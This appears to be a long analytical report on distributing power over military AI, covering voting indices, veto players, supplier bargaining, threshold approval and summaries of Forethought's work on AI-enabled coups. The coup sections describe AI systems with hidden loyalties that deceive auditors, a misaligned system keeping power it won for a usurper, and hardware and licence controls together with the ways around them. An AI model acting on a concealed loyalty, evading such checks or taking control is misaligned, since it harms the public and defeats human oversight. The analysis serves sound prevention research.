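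The assumption that voters decide independently is also the main empirical weakness of the Banzhaf index. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested it on American and European elections. If people voted like tossed coins, making an electorate 100 times larger would make each voter about 10 times less likely to decide the result. The paper found that each voter becomes about 100 times less likely to do so, roughly in proportion to the electorate's size, because large elections are close less often than the coin-toss model predicts. The data come from mass elections, not councils of five, but council members who read the same intelligence reports or owe their jobs to the same president are also unlikely to vote independently. The indices are therefore more reliable for describing a voting rule than for predicting how people will behave under it.

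### What another veto adds

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) takes account of what members want. A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before the current policy can change. Greece's parliament can change a law alone, while the United States needs the House, the Senate and the president, or two thirds of both chambers if the president objects. Tsebelis mentions that army officials may be veto players in some political systems. A general with no vote would be a veto player if ministers refused to act without his agreement.

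Policy is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and their aims are further apart. Until 1987, for example, each government in the European Community could in effect block legislation in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then allowed the Council to decide by qualified majority, and within five years the member states had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The new rule may not have been the only cause, since governments that gave up their vetoes presumably also wanted the market.

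Adding a veto player sometimes has no effect. Policies on military AI can be placed on a scale from 0, a total ban, to 10, complete freedom. Assume that the current rule is at 1 and that each player prefers whatever is closer to its favourite. A legislature that would like a 3 will accept anything between 1 and 5. A president who would like an 8 will accept all of those too, so the two can agree on anything in that range. A defence agency that would like a 6 also accepts everything in the range, so giving it a veto changes nothing. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*, and it happens whenever a new veto player's position lies between those of the existing ones. Giving a veto to a regulator that would like a 2 would cut the range in half, because the regulator accepts only what lies between 1 and 3.

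A useful test for proposals to add members to an oversight body is whether the new members' aims differ from those of the existing members. If each of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force had to sign off on a policy, and each wanted what the president wanted, requiring their signatures as well as the president's would add no further check. Giving a veto to someone with different aims would add one, but it would also make useful changes harder.

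Vetoes also protect whoever interprets the existing rule. Suppose the rule on military AI is vague and the defence department decides what it means. If the legislature is at 3 and the president is at 8, the department can choose any position between them. Any correction would make either the legislature or the president worse off, so one of them would block it. If they were at 5 and 6, the department could choose only within that one-point range. Tsebelis uses this reasoning to explain how American courts could make changes as large as ending school segregation, and he expects bureaucracies to be more independent for the same reason. Dividing the power to make rules can therefore give more power to the officials, officers or developer's staff who apply them.

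The simple model leaves out delay. Tsebelis and Jeannette Money found that upper chambers without a veto, such as the British House of Lords, had stopped bills by delaying them until an election. A body that could delay an AI rule for a year might have similar leverage if the models the rule was written for were obsolete by then.

### One buyer and many suppliers

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the *Shapley value*, which divides the gains from a joint project by giving each participant the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Analysts can use the Shapley value to calculate how a defence ministry's leverage changes when more companies can supply the ministry.

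Suppose a deal is worth 1 and the ministry needs any one of *n* equally good suppliers. If the ministry joins first, the next supplier to join makes the deal possible and gets the credit. In every other order, a supplier is already waiting, so the ministry makes the deal possible and gets the credit. The ministry comes first in 1/(*n* + 1) of the orders, so its value is *n*/(*n* + 1), and the suppliers share the remaining 1/(*n* + 1). If the ministry needs all the suppliers together, every participant is indispensable and each gets 1/(*n* + 1).

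| Suppliers | Buyer's share if any one will do | Each supplier's share | Buyer's share if it needs all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% | 25% |
| 8 | 89% | 1% | 11% |

Having several suppliers strengthens a single military buyer, provided they can replace one another. If three companies each train a frontier model, the ministry's share rises from 50% to 75%. If instead one company makes the chips, another runs the data centres and a third trains the model, the ministry's share falls to 25%. The Pentagon has eight suppliers, not all of which are substitutes, so it falls between these two cases.

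A ministry that can choose among three interchangeable developers is protected against one that tries to dictate policy, but also against one that refuses to help with something illegal. If one refuses, the ministry can turn to the other two, and its share falls only from 75% to 67%. If all three refuse, there is no deal. A company's limits therefore restrain the ministry only if its rivals have similar limits or the law imposes them on everyone.

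The suppliers could also bargain as one, which would reduce the ministry's share back to 50%. If only two of three suppliers merge, the merged company gets 17%, the same as the two had together before, while the third supplier's share doubles from 8% to 17%. Suppliers therefore have a reason to let others merge, and competition law might stop all of them from acting together.

Requiring the legislature's consent for each purchase would also reduce the ministry's leverage. With three substitute suppliers, the ministry and the legislature would each have 45% of the power, and the suppliers would share the other 10%. This cuts the ministry's share sharply without giving the companies more. It works only if the legislature can judge what it is approving and is willing to say no, since a legislature that always agrees with the ministry would in effect be part of the buyer.

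The Shapley value averages contributions, so these percentages don't forecast prices. If two identical companies competed hard on price, the ministry might keep almost the whole gain, and the model probably understates its advantage in that case. But the cost of switching models leaves the ministry closer to having a single supplier than one would think from the number of contracts.

### How many people should have to agree

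*Threshold approval* requires at least *k* out of *n* holders to consent to an action. A rule of this kind protects the internet's root key, and one could apply to releasing a model or copying the files that contain it. The rule can fail if a faction captures enough holders to act, through bribes, threats or loyalty, or if too few holders are available to approve something that everyone wants.

With five holders, let a faction have a 10% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. A 3-of-5 rule then fails if the faction captures three, four or all five, and the chance of this is

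*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086*

or 0.86%. (The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four holders out of five.) That is a large improvement on a single holder, whom the faction captures 10% of the time.

A single event might also capture all five holders at once. A president might appoint all of them and dismiss any who resist, or soldiers might seize the building where they meet. If the chance of such an event is 5%, the chance of failure rises from 0.86% to 5.8% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086), nearly seven times as high. The last column of the table assumes that each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time.

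| Consents needed | Capture, holders independent | Capture, with a 5% shared risk | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

A 5-of-5 rule prevents action 41% of the time, with or without the shared risk. If the holders are independent, it almost rules out capture. With the shared risk, it lowers the chance of capture only from 5.8% under the 3-of-5 rule to 5.0%. Halving the shared risk to 2.5% would help more, because it would lower the chance of capture under the 3-of-5 rule to 3.3% and leave that rule's availability unchanged.

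The same arithmetic shows the limits of Madison's remedy of size. Under majority rule with independent holders, the chance of capture falls from 2.8% with three holders to 0.86% with five and 0.27% with seven. With the shared risk, it falls only from 7.7% to 5.8% and then 5.3%. Most of the remaining danger comes from what the holders have in common, which recruiting more of the same kind of people does not change. Madison's other rule, that officials should not owe their appointments to one another, addresses it more directly. For AI, the common factor could also be technical, such as all five holders relying on the same company's model to judge whether a release was safe.

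Madison's remark about distrust suggests a further advantage of high thresholds. If each holder whom a plotter approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the plot, a plot that needs one holder stays secret 80% of the time, one that needs three 51%, and one that needs five 33%. This is the best case for high thresholds, because a careful plotter would start with the holders least likely to report it.

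The right threshold also depends on what happens if the holders can't act. A stalled release is often tolerable, but a stalled shutdown leaves a dangerous system running. One could let any single holder order a temporary halt and require three to make it permanent. But a faction could then disrupt a rival's work by capturing only one holder, the same worry Madison had about the president's veto. The faction's chance of capturing one is at least 41%.

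These probabilities are all illustrative. The shared risk is especially hard to estimate because the event may never have happened to these holders. The comparison between rules is more reliable than any single figure because it holds for a wide range of small probabilities.

### Influence that no rule grants

Members of a council can make agreements outside the voting rules. On the nine-vote council with a quota of 5, the defence ministry and the university body have 5 votes between them. If they secretly agreed always to vote together, they would decide everything and the other three members would have no power. If the four smaller members formed an alliance instead, the defence ministry's share of the power would fall from 64% to zero. Napel describes versions of the indices for members who vote as a bloc, but an analyst can use them only if the bloc is known to exist.

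Whoever writes the proposals may gain more than a member with extra votes. Suppose that, on the earlier scale of military AI policies, the current rule is at 2 and the council's decisive middle member prefers 5. If the middle member writes the proposal, the council adopts 5. If the defence ministry prefers 7, writes the proposal and allows no amendments, the middle member accepts 7 because it is closer to 5 than 2 is, and the ministry gets its preferred policy without any extra votes. Tsebelis applies the same logic to referendums, where whoever chooses the question can often choose the result. A president who controls both the question and its timing can use a referendum to bypass the legislature.

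Such effects have led some political scientists to reject power indices for procedures with several stages. Napel quotes a call by Garrett and Tsebelis for "a moratorium on the proliferation of index-based studies" of the European Union. He and Mika Widgrén compared the indices for one European procedure with a model that included strategy, and found the indices to be rather good first approximations. This gives some support for using the indices where the procedure is known and public, but much military decision-making about AI follows procedures that are neither known nor public.

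Persuasion changes the inputs to all of these models. With a quota of 6, a proposal from the defence ministry passes 75% of the time if each other member has a 50% chance of supporting it. If a briefing from the ministry's experts raised that chance to 80%, the proposal would pass 98% of the time. Every member would still have the same number of votes, and the ministry's share of the power on either index would be unchanged. If the briefing were classified, the council could check it only with cleared staff of its own, and hiring them might do more to limit the ministry than changing the quota again.

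## Scenario analysis: AI that replaces people, and proposals to spread access to it

Voting rules and bargains with suppliers both assume that decisions need people. A board member who withholds consent matters only if the others can't go ahead without her, and an engineer's resignation matters only if somebody has to do his job. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI removed that need. It was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, and describes capabilities far beyond those of AI systems at the time. It can therefore show how a danger might arise, but not when or whether it will.

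### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises:

1. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers fight for them, civil servants carry out their orders, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both.
2. AI could come to do this work better than human experts, including physical work through robots.
3. Governments and armies would use it that way, because their rivals might or because a crisis left little time for caution.
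4. A few people could decide whose instructions the systems follow.
5. The same few people might have far better AI than anyone who tried to stop them.

If all of these are true, a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without winning many supporters. In Emerson's terms, a ruler who can get soldiers' work from robots has another source for it, so the soldiers' threat to refuse an order loses its force.

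The argument holds even if the estimated number of AI workers is much too high. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human worker. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, making them equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that a copy needs no more computing power than a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, the company would still have the equivalent of 5 to 50 million workers, more than the number of active-duty soldiers in any country. Overestimating the system's abilities would weaken the argument more, because adding copies doesn't help with a task that the system can't do.

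### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

Forethought derives three risk factors from these premises, two of which concern loyalty. A loyal system here is one that puts a particular person's instructions above the law and above everyone else's instructions.

*Loyalty to one leader* does not have to be secret. Suppose an army buys combat robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developer trains them to follow both his orders and the law without settling which comes first. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said he can't be confident that the text of the American Constitution rules out such an army, although he thinks its purpose does.

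An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if it appears to serve an institution but favours somebody else. Company executives are the most likely to want this, because a head of state can often demand obedience openly. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier if AI takes over AI research, because fewer people would see how a company builds each model, and outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company does.

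*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much better AI than everyone else. Training costs keep the number of developers small. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Inside each company, the most dangerous capabilities will probably be limited to fewer and fewer staff, perhaps for a good reason such as keeping weapons research away from terrorists. But if a chief executive or a president can claim an exemption from these safety rules, the rules give that person exclusive access.

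These risk factors reinforce one another, since someone with exclusive access could use it to hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools would detect. Davidson thinks that openly loyal military robots alone would be enough for a president to stage a coup, but is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without them.

The AI would not have to replace a whole army either. In *Seizing Power*, a book on military coups, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to end up on the winning side, so a minority can win if the rest believe it already has. Davidson draws on this to conclude that 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This complicates Schake's view that the military should stay inert while courts and the legislature check the executive, because an inert army helps whoever moves first. A single line of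 policy in the software could also make a whole army inert at once.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, which he called "very made up". He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely, such as a small number of developers and executives who would like somewhat more power. He was less sure that one of them would decide to do something egregious, or that the attempt would work. If those two steps have a 40% chance each, the result is 16% before any discount for the other conditions. At 20% each it is 4%, and at 60% each it is 36%, so the estimate depends mostly on those two guesses. Davidson wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come through either a company or a government. He thinks the risk is very large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia.

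### Concentration without a coup

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. In this scenario, some companies and governments get much better AI than others, as if their workforces had grown ten or a hundred times larger while their rivals' stayed the same. They use this advantage to make better deals and turn the public against their opponents. Inside each organisation, AI replaces staff who might have objected, and control passes to a few people at the top.

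Meanwhile, most people lose the value of their labour, the one asset nobody can confiscate from them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, as in some oil-rich states that do not need their citizens' taxes. Wealth also turns into power faster. A billionaire today has trouble finding, training and coordinating a million workers, but in this scenario could add a million copies of an AI system as soon as the computing power was available.

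Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to abolish elections. In her scenario, political parties use AI from large companies to help choose candidates, the candidates compete by promising the most generous benefits, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Citizens can still vote, but they have less influence over what the government does. Safeguards against coups would do little in this scenario, since an AI system trained to obey the law would have no illegal order to refuse.

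The obvious objection is that almost everybody would lose from this, including many of today's elites, so they should join forces to prevent it. Hadshar answers that events may move faster than institutions can respond, people may mistake a permanent shift for ordinary corruption, and rising investment returns may keep many elites content. She also expects people to need AI to filter the large volume of information, so those who control the filters could influence journalists and judges as well as voters. These reasons explain how resistance could fail, but they aren't evidence that it would. Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level, so her argument also depends on machines learning to do nearly all valuable work.

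### Which tasks still need people, and for how long

Seizing power takes fewer people than keeping it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic regime after widespread discontent. Its soldiers could take over the state, but the country could function well only if the rest of society cooperated. A usurper who replaced soldiers with robots would still need people to run farms, hospitals and power stations until machines could do that too. AI could therefore make a coup easier well before it could make one permanent.

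Tasks also differ in how easily AI can learn them. Davidson expected AI to learn persuasion fairly early, because models train on huge numbers of conversations. He expected it to learn political strategy later than coding or mathematics. A computer can quickly check whether a program works, while a political plan plays out slowly in a complicated society.

Armed forces raise a further difficulty for anyone outside the chain of command. They would probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and people or other AI systems would review the designs. An executive who had hidden a loyalty in one general-purpose model would have to extend it to all of those systems, which Davidson thinks might be impossible. A president could ask for loyal systems publicly, which would make the technical problem easier but give his opponents more time to object.

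Partial automation could strengthen the people who remain. If a company cuts its safety team from a hundred engineers to five, each of the five may be harder to replace, and a threat by all of them to resign could stop a release. They would lose this leverage once AI could do their jobs too. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence after that point. To do so, they would need to secure a right to it, for example in a contract or the company's charter, while the company still needs them.

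### Could a usurper trust the machines?

Filan suggested that doubts about an AI system's obedience might deter an executive from using it in a coup. If he manages to hide a loyalty to himself in the system, he learns that AI systems can conceal their aims. He should then worry that this one is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims nobody intended, and that it will keep the power it wins for him. Even if he is 95% sure that it will obey him, a coup would carry a 5% chance of leaving the system in control of the country.

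Whether this deters him depends on what he wants. Suppose his present position is worth 10 to him and losing control of the AI is worth 0. Ignoring other ways to fail, he will attempt a coup if success is worth more than about 10.5. If he regards losing control as a catastrophe worth −100, success must be worth more than about 15.8. The risk is therefore most likely to deter people who are already content or who care what happens to everyone else, and they were probably less likely to attempt a coup anyway.

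Davidson also replied that a company that has already released its AI widely has accepted most of the risk that the AI is misaligned, and that the company may have private tests the AI has never learned to cheat. But he conceded that plotters would probably need to spread their AI faster and further than they otherwise would, so fear of misalignment could hold them back. That fear will not stop a president who wrongly believes that his robots are obedient, and he may lose the country to them later.

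Some readers argued online that preventing coups might instead do harm, if a human takeover is less bad than an AI takeover and would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. Others replied that a coup gives a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take over, because the usurper must trust the system when most of the people who could supervise it oppose him. The reply seems right about the coup attempt itself, but it doesn't settle whether every safeguard against coups also reduces the risk from misaligned AI. Testing models for hidden aims should reduce both risks, but increasing the number of developers might not.

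### Who would gain from spreading access

Proposals to spread capable AI more widely would move leverage in different directions.

| Proposal | Who gains leverage, and how | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers instead of one national project | Buyers and outside testers, who have an alternative | Faster racing, and more sites to protect from theft |
| Access for legislatures, courts and auditors | These bodies, which can check what others tell them | Access may mean little without computing power or skill |
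| Military procurement from independent suppliers | The army, which can do without any one supplier | One dishonest supplier may be enough |
| Open weights | Anyone with the computers to run the model, including armies | Misuse that nobody can monitor or reverse |
| Chips that need several parties' approval | The approvers, who each hold part of a veto | Delay, and dependence on whoever designs the chip |

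### One project or several

Forethought opposes merging American AI development into a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. Outsiders would struggle to test the project's systems, because nobody else would have comparable AI. The project would have no competitors and so less reason to share its best models. The whole government would also depend on one supplier, and a flaw in its systems would affect every department. On the other side, a merger would end the race between American companies, which might allow more work on safety, and could make models harder to steal. An essay on the same question, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, calls the balance very unclear but guesses that centralising would probably do more harm than good. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at every kind of mental work.)

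*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies. The partnership would get most of the advanced chips first and carry out most of the largest training runs, though private companies could still train models. The paper acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from four to one, but argues that rising costs may leave very few developers anyway, and that the partnership should be compared with a single corporate or national project. That comparison is fair if costs do leave only one developer. In late 2026 several American companies still train frontier models, so for now the partnership would itself cause much of the concentration.

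A domestic merger could also speed up the international AI race. An essay in Lawfare warns that a secret, militarised project would increase public suspicion of AI and contribute to a contest with China that the United States might lose, because China is good at building power plants and other large infrastructure. The effect on the risk of theft is uncertain. A single project has fewer sites to defend, but its existence might convince a rival government that AI is worth stealing sooner.

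Having more than one project may matter more than the exact number. *ai centralization and the one ring* argues that multiple projects could remove much of the concern about a dominant one. Davidson told AXRP that two companies would provide many of the benefits of having several projects, since each could test the other's systems for hidden loyalties. He thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the arrangements at the time of the interview, which barely constrained companies, but that several regulated companies would be safer still.

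Having several AI companies offers less protection against a head of state, who can turn to a rival if one company refuses. Davidson thinks a few companies might be in a weak position if the government demanded models without safeguards. Legal limits on all the companies would help only if someone other than the head of state could enforce those limits.

Some proposals combine features of a single project with features of several. Forethought suggests that if a government creates a single project, it should let multiple organisations sell access to the models. Congress, the courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project, and no official inside it would have too much power to act alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also considers a single project, and proposes seven safety features for one under direct government control. Hadshar told Qureshi that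 she preferred a model based on Intelsat, originally an international organisation for communications satellites, in which an international body would hire several competing developers. In 2026, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues proposed that public, private and open-source models should compete, while an independent oversight body with subpoena power dealt with systemic dangers. They argue that distributed systems handle large shocks poorly. Their proposal would divide development but centralise inspection, which would give whoever appointed the inspectors leverage over every developer.

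Fear of a coup could concentrate power further. A president who believes that a rival might seize power through an AI company has a reason to put his own allies in charge of it. Hadshar worries that a safeguard against one kind of power grab could make another kind more likely. Restraining company executives would not be worthwhile if it gave a president exclusive access to the AI.

### Access for the people who check

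Forethought proposes sharing access to AI according to its capabilities. Few people would use military capabilities, and several government bodies would oversee them. Developers would give cyber capabilities first to the people who protect important systems, and research capabilities to employees and auditors. Models that are good at strategy would go to the public if possible. If not, they would go to a wide group, including board members, all political parties and foreign governments, who would all have the same access as the president and the company's executives.

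Spreading access to AI mostly addresses the problem of information that others can't check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a legislature with its own capable AI is more likely to be informed, which reduces the executive's real authority. Courts could use AI to test a department's technical claims, and auditors could use it to look for hidden loyalties. But none of them would gain a new legal power to stop anything, so an auditor who finds a problem would still need someone with a veto to act on it.

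Access to a model may also mean little without enough computing power to use it. Suppose the president's staff can run a million copies of a model and a legislative committee can run a hundred. The staff can draft and compare thousands of plans while the committee examines a few. Forethought recognises this problem and recommends extra rules against misuse if a few people control most of the computing power. Checking a plan usually takes less work than making one, so the committee doesn't need a million copies, but it needs enough to examine a reasonable sample, and staff who know what to ask. It should probably also get its model from a different developer, since a system with a hidden loyalty could give bad advice to everyone except the person it serves.

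Sharing access is risky because every extra user might leak or misuse the model, but adding the first few users does the most to prevent a coup. Going from one user to ten independent ones ends exclusive access and adds only nine people to monitor. Expanding from there to ten million would add much less protection against a coup and make monitoring far harder. If a capability is too dangerous even for ten users, Forethought wants several trusted parties to see logs of how the one authorised group uses it.

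### Independent suppliers for the military

Forethought wants armies to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no supplier could stage a coup by tampering with its own products. It adds that the suppliers must not all use the same developer's AI to design the weapons, because armies would then depend on one company despite having separate contracts.

The proposal is in tension with Davidson's view that 10% of the systems could be enough for a coup. If one dishonest supplier can succeed while the other suppliers' machines stand idle, each added supplier increases the risk. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 14%. If a coup needed two dishonest suppliers, the chance would be only 0.7%. Buying from several suppliers therefore works only if the honest suppliers' machines would resist.

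Davidson suggests building that resistance into each machine. One company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down, so a plotter would need both AIs. This would also give each company leverage over the army. Generals might object that a fault in either system, or a quarrel with either supplier, could disable their robots in battle.

### Open weights

A developer that releases a model with *open weights* publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough computers can run, copy and change the model. This is the most complete form of dispersal, because the developer can't take the model back and its customers no longer need its permission. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare competition among open, public and private models to antitrust law during the New Deal, when Americans saw it as a way to discipline concentrated private power.

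Open weights weaken technical factions, but they can also remove a limit on the military. If a company refuses to let its model select targets, a defence ministry could take an open model of similar quality and train it to do so. Neither the company's refusal nor a resignation by its engineers would then have much effect.

Published models are less effective against exclusive access than they first appear. A published model helps the public keep up with a government or company only if it is nearly as good as the best private one and people can afford to run it. Developers also use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought warns that a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capability if AI were speeding up its own development.

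The main objection is misuse. Further training can remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor the copies. Forethought thinks that developers could publish most capabilities with negligible risk, but not those for weapons research. Davidson said that governments might at some point have to restrict open models to prevent biological attacks, depending on how far ahead private models are and how quickly defences improve. He still ranks coups above terrorism as a danger, because many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. That is a reason to give wide access to models that help with analysis and strategy, but not to publish models that can design weapons.

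### Approval built into hardware

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would still need the officers' cooperation. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. However, if ordinary software enforces these rules, anyone who can rewrite it can remove them.

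Chips might be harder to tamper with. Filan proposed chips that check whether a developer is running the model it claims to run. Outside testers would examine a model and record its *hash*, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. The chips would regularly compare this with the hash of the model in use, which would be different if the weights had changed. Davidson wants developers to also deposit a copy of each model in a secure place, so that better tests could expose a hidden loyalty years later and executives who considered hiding one would know they couldn't destroy the evidence.

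This would reveal a substitute model, but it wouldn't stop the owner from misusing the approved one. A stricter chip could run only with a current licence, which could require signatures from, say, three of five holders. The holders could then stop the chip by declining to renew the licence. This veto would offer some protection even against force, because soldiers who occupied the data centre would still need to find and coerce three holders in different places. As with any threshold rule, the protection would be much weaker if the same president had appointed all five.

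The chip's designer would also gain leverage, because a secret way around the lock would give it more power than any single signatory. The lock would not affect chips that lack it, including older ones and those made in other countries. A licence also covers a model rather than a purpose. Forethought points out that steps towards a coup can look like lobbying or other legal work, so the holders might keep renewing a licence for a model that somebody was misusing. To detect misuse, they would need access to the model's logs, and people or AI systems to read them.

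Armies would resist anything that slowed them down in a war. Forethought proposes a simpler control for emergencies, a remote off-switch that people operate without relying on the AI's judgment. A switch can act quickly, but whoever holds it could also disarm the country. Requiring several people to press it would reduce that danger but make it slower to use.

These controls don't specify what AI systems should do if the approvers disagree about the law. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse illegal orders, but Filan objected that laws are often ambiguous and that some illegal acts turn out well, such as the American colonies' break with Britain. Davidson agreed that a country with an automated army would have to decide in advance whom the army would obey in a constitutional crisis. People currently decide this during the crisis, partly by refusing to cooperate.

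A government could train the machines to follow a court or committee that interprets the rules, but the members of that body could then stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and Congress, but a machine that always deferred to the court would obey. Forethought therefore prefers machines that predict what such a body would decide if its members acted in good faith, though it admits that this is harder to define.

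## Statistics and surveys on armed forces: divided commands, coups and public deference

Soldiers have often had to decide during a crisis whom to obey. Political scientists have counts of these crises going back to 1950, so there is far more statistical evidence about armies than about AI companies. This evidence helps assess whether dividing armed force among rivals makes a takeover less likely, and whether the public would back civilians who overruled their generals.

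### What the coup data count

Many studies use a dataset of coups that the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne built and still update. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts an event as a coup attempt if soldiers or other powerful people inside the state openly try to remove the sitting chief executive by illegal means. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they preferred a rule that anyone can check to guesses about what the plotters wanted.

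They began with 14 earlier lists, which together contained 2,141 possible coups, and checked each doubtful one against newspapers and other records. Their final list had 457 attempts. Some of the cases they left out are also relevant to leverage. They dropped plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression, and 52 self-coups, because in those the chief executive is the perpetrator. They also dropped pressure that was legal or that left the leader in place, so the data exclude the Argentine military forcing the president's whole cabinet to resign in 1959 and a Thai general "bluntly" advising his prime minister to step down in 2008.

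A country with no recorded coups may still have an army that gets its way on most questions. The dataset also doesn't cover presidents who use obedient forces to stay in power illegally, which is one of the main dangers in the scenarios about AI-enabled coups.

The definition of a coup includes attempts by civilians. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. Powell and Thyne note that civilians in government often start a coup and the military later decides whether it succeeds. A list of purely military coups would therefore miss many failures.

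### How often coups happen

VOA's *By The Numbers* breaks down the Powell and Thyne data up to 3 October 2023 by region. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Region | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 220 | 109 | 50% |
| Latin America | 146 | 70 | 48% |
| East Asia | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| Middle East | 44 | 21 | 48% |
| Europe | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| South Asia | 16 | 10 | 63% |
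| World | 492 | 245 | 50% |

The total has grown since then. In the last three months of 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried and failed to do so in Benin, where the government regained control within a day, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* In August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and said that substantial revisions to the data would follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives the total as "more than 490", which is probably the right level of precision.

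Coup attempts are rare in any given country and year. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* records 491 coups in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one for every 25. Coups have also become less frequent, falling from an average of 12.3 a year worldwide in the 1960s to 2.44 in the 2010s, according to The Hindu's calculations from the same data.

The success rate of coups depends on what counts as a coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, so the claim that "half of all coups succeed" leaves out plots that the police break up in advance.

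Even the 50% does not mean that a randomly chosen group of officers would have an even chance. Failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that they move only when they have some assurance of success. The rate describes the plots that looked promising to people with a great deal to lose. This may also be why success rates sometimes rise while attempts fall. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, well above the average since 1950, although coups had become much less common by then. (With 18 cases, luck could account for some of this.)

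Powell told VOA that coups have become increasingly limited to the poorest countries. Insurgencies and leaders who lack legitimacy also raise the risk, as does a recent coup, which can set off others. Mali had four attempts in a decade after twenty years with none. VOA also reports that Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer found three strong predictors: a country's history of coups, the legitimacy of its government, and the strength of its civil society. Civil society strength is the closest measure of civilian constituencies in the coup statistics. The finding fits the idea that unions, churches and associations make a country harder to seize, though repeated coups would also make it harder for strong associations to grow.

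### Setting armed forces against each other

Rulers who fear their own officers often set up armed bodies outside the regular military's command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia, so that one can resist another. This is called *counterbalancing*. It applies dispersal to force, the last of the five sources of leverage.

Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves against coups. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, kept a parallel army beside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the armed forces and one another. The parallel army had to be loyal, near the capital, and strong enough to stop a small conspiracy from winning in a few hours, but it didn't need to be able to defeat the regular army. Quinlivan chose these three cases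 because their rulers had survived, so his article explains how counterbalancing might work but can't show how often it fails.

Erica De Bruin has tested it on a much larger scale. Her paper *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combined yearly data on countries' security forces with sixteen case studies. Her book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), uses data on 110 countries over fifty years. The results differ for whether anyone attempts a coup, whether the attempt succeeds, and what happens afterwards.

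De Bruin's clearest finding is that a coup attempt is less likely to succeed when a ruler has counterweights to the army. She attributes this mainly to the incentives of soldiers in the rival forces, some of whom have reason to resist. She found less support for the other obvious explanation, that separate forces have more trouble coordinating a joint coup.

Counterbalancing does much worse at preventing coup attempts. An earlier conference paper by De Bruin, which Hamilton College summarised, found that it often provokes the coups it is meant to prevent. The book attributes this to regular officers resenting the new force. In Ghana, for example, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard that was better equipped than much of the army, and officers who resented it overthrew him in February 1966. The guard fought but gave up within the day.

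Whether the ruler is safer overall depends on the product of two probabilities:

*chance of being overthrown = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds*

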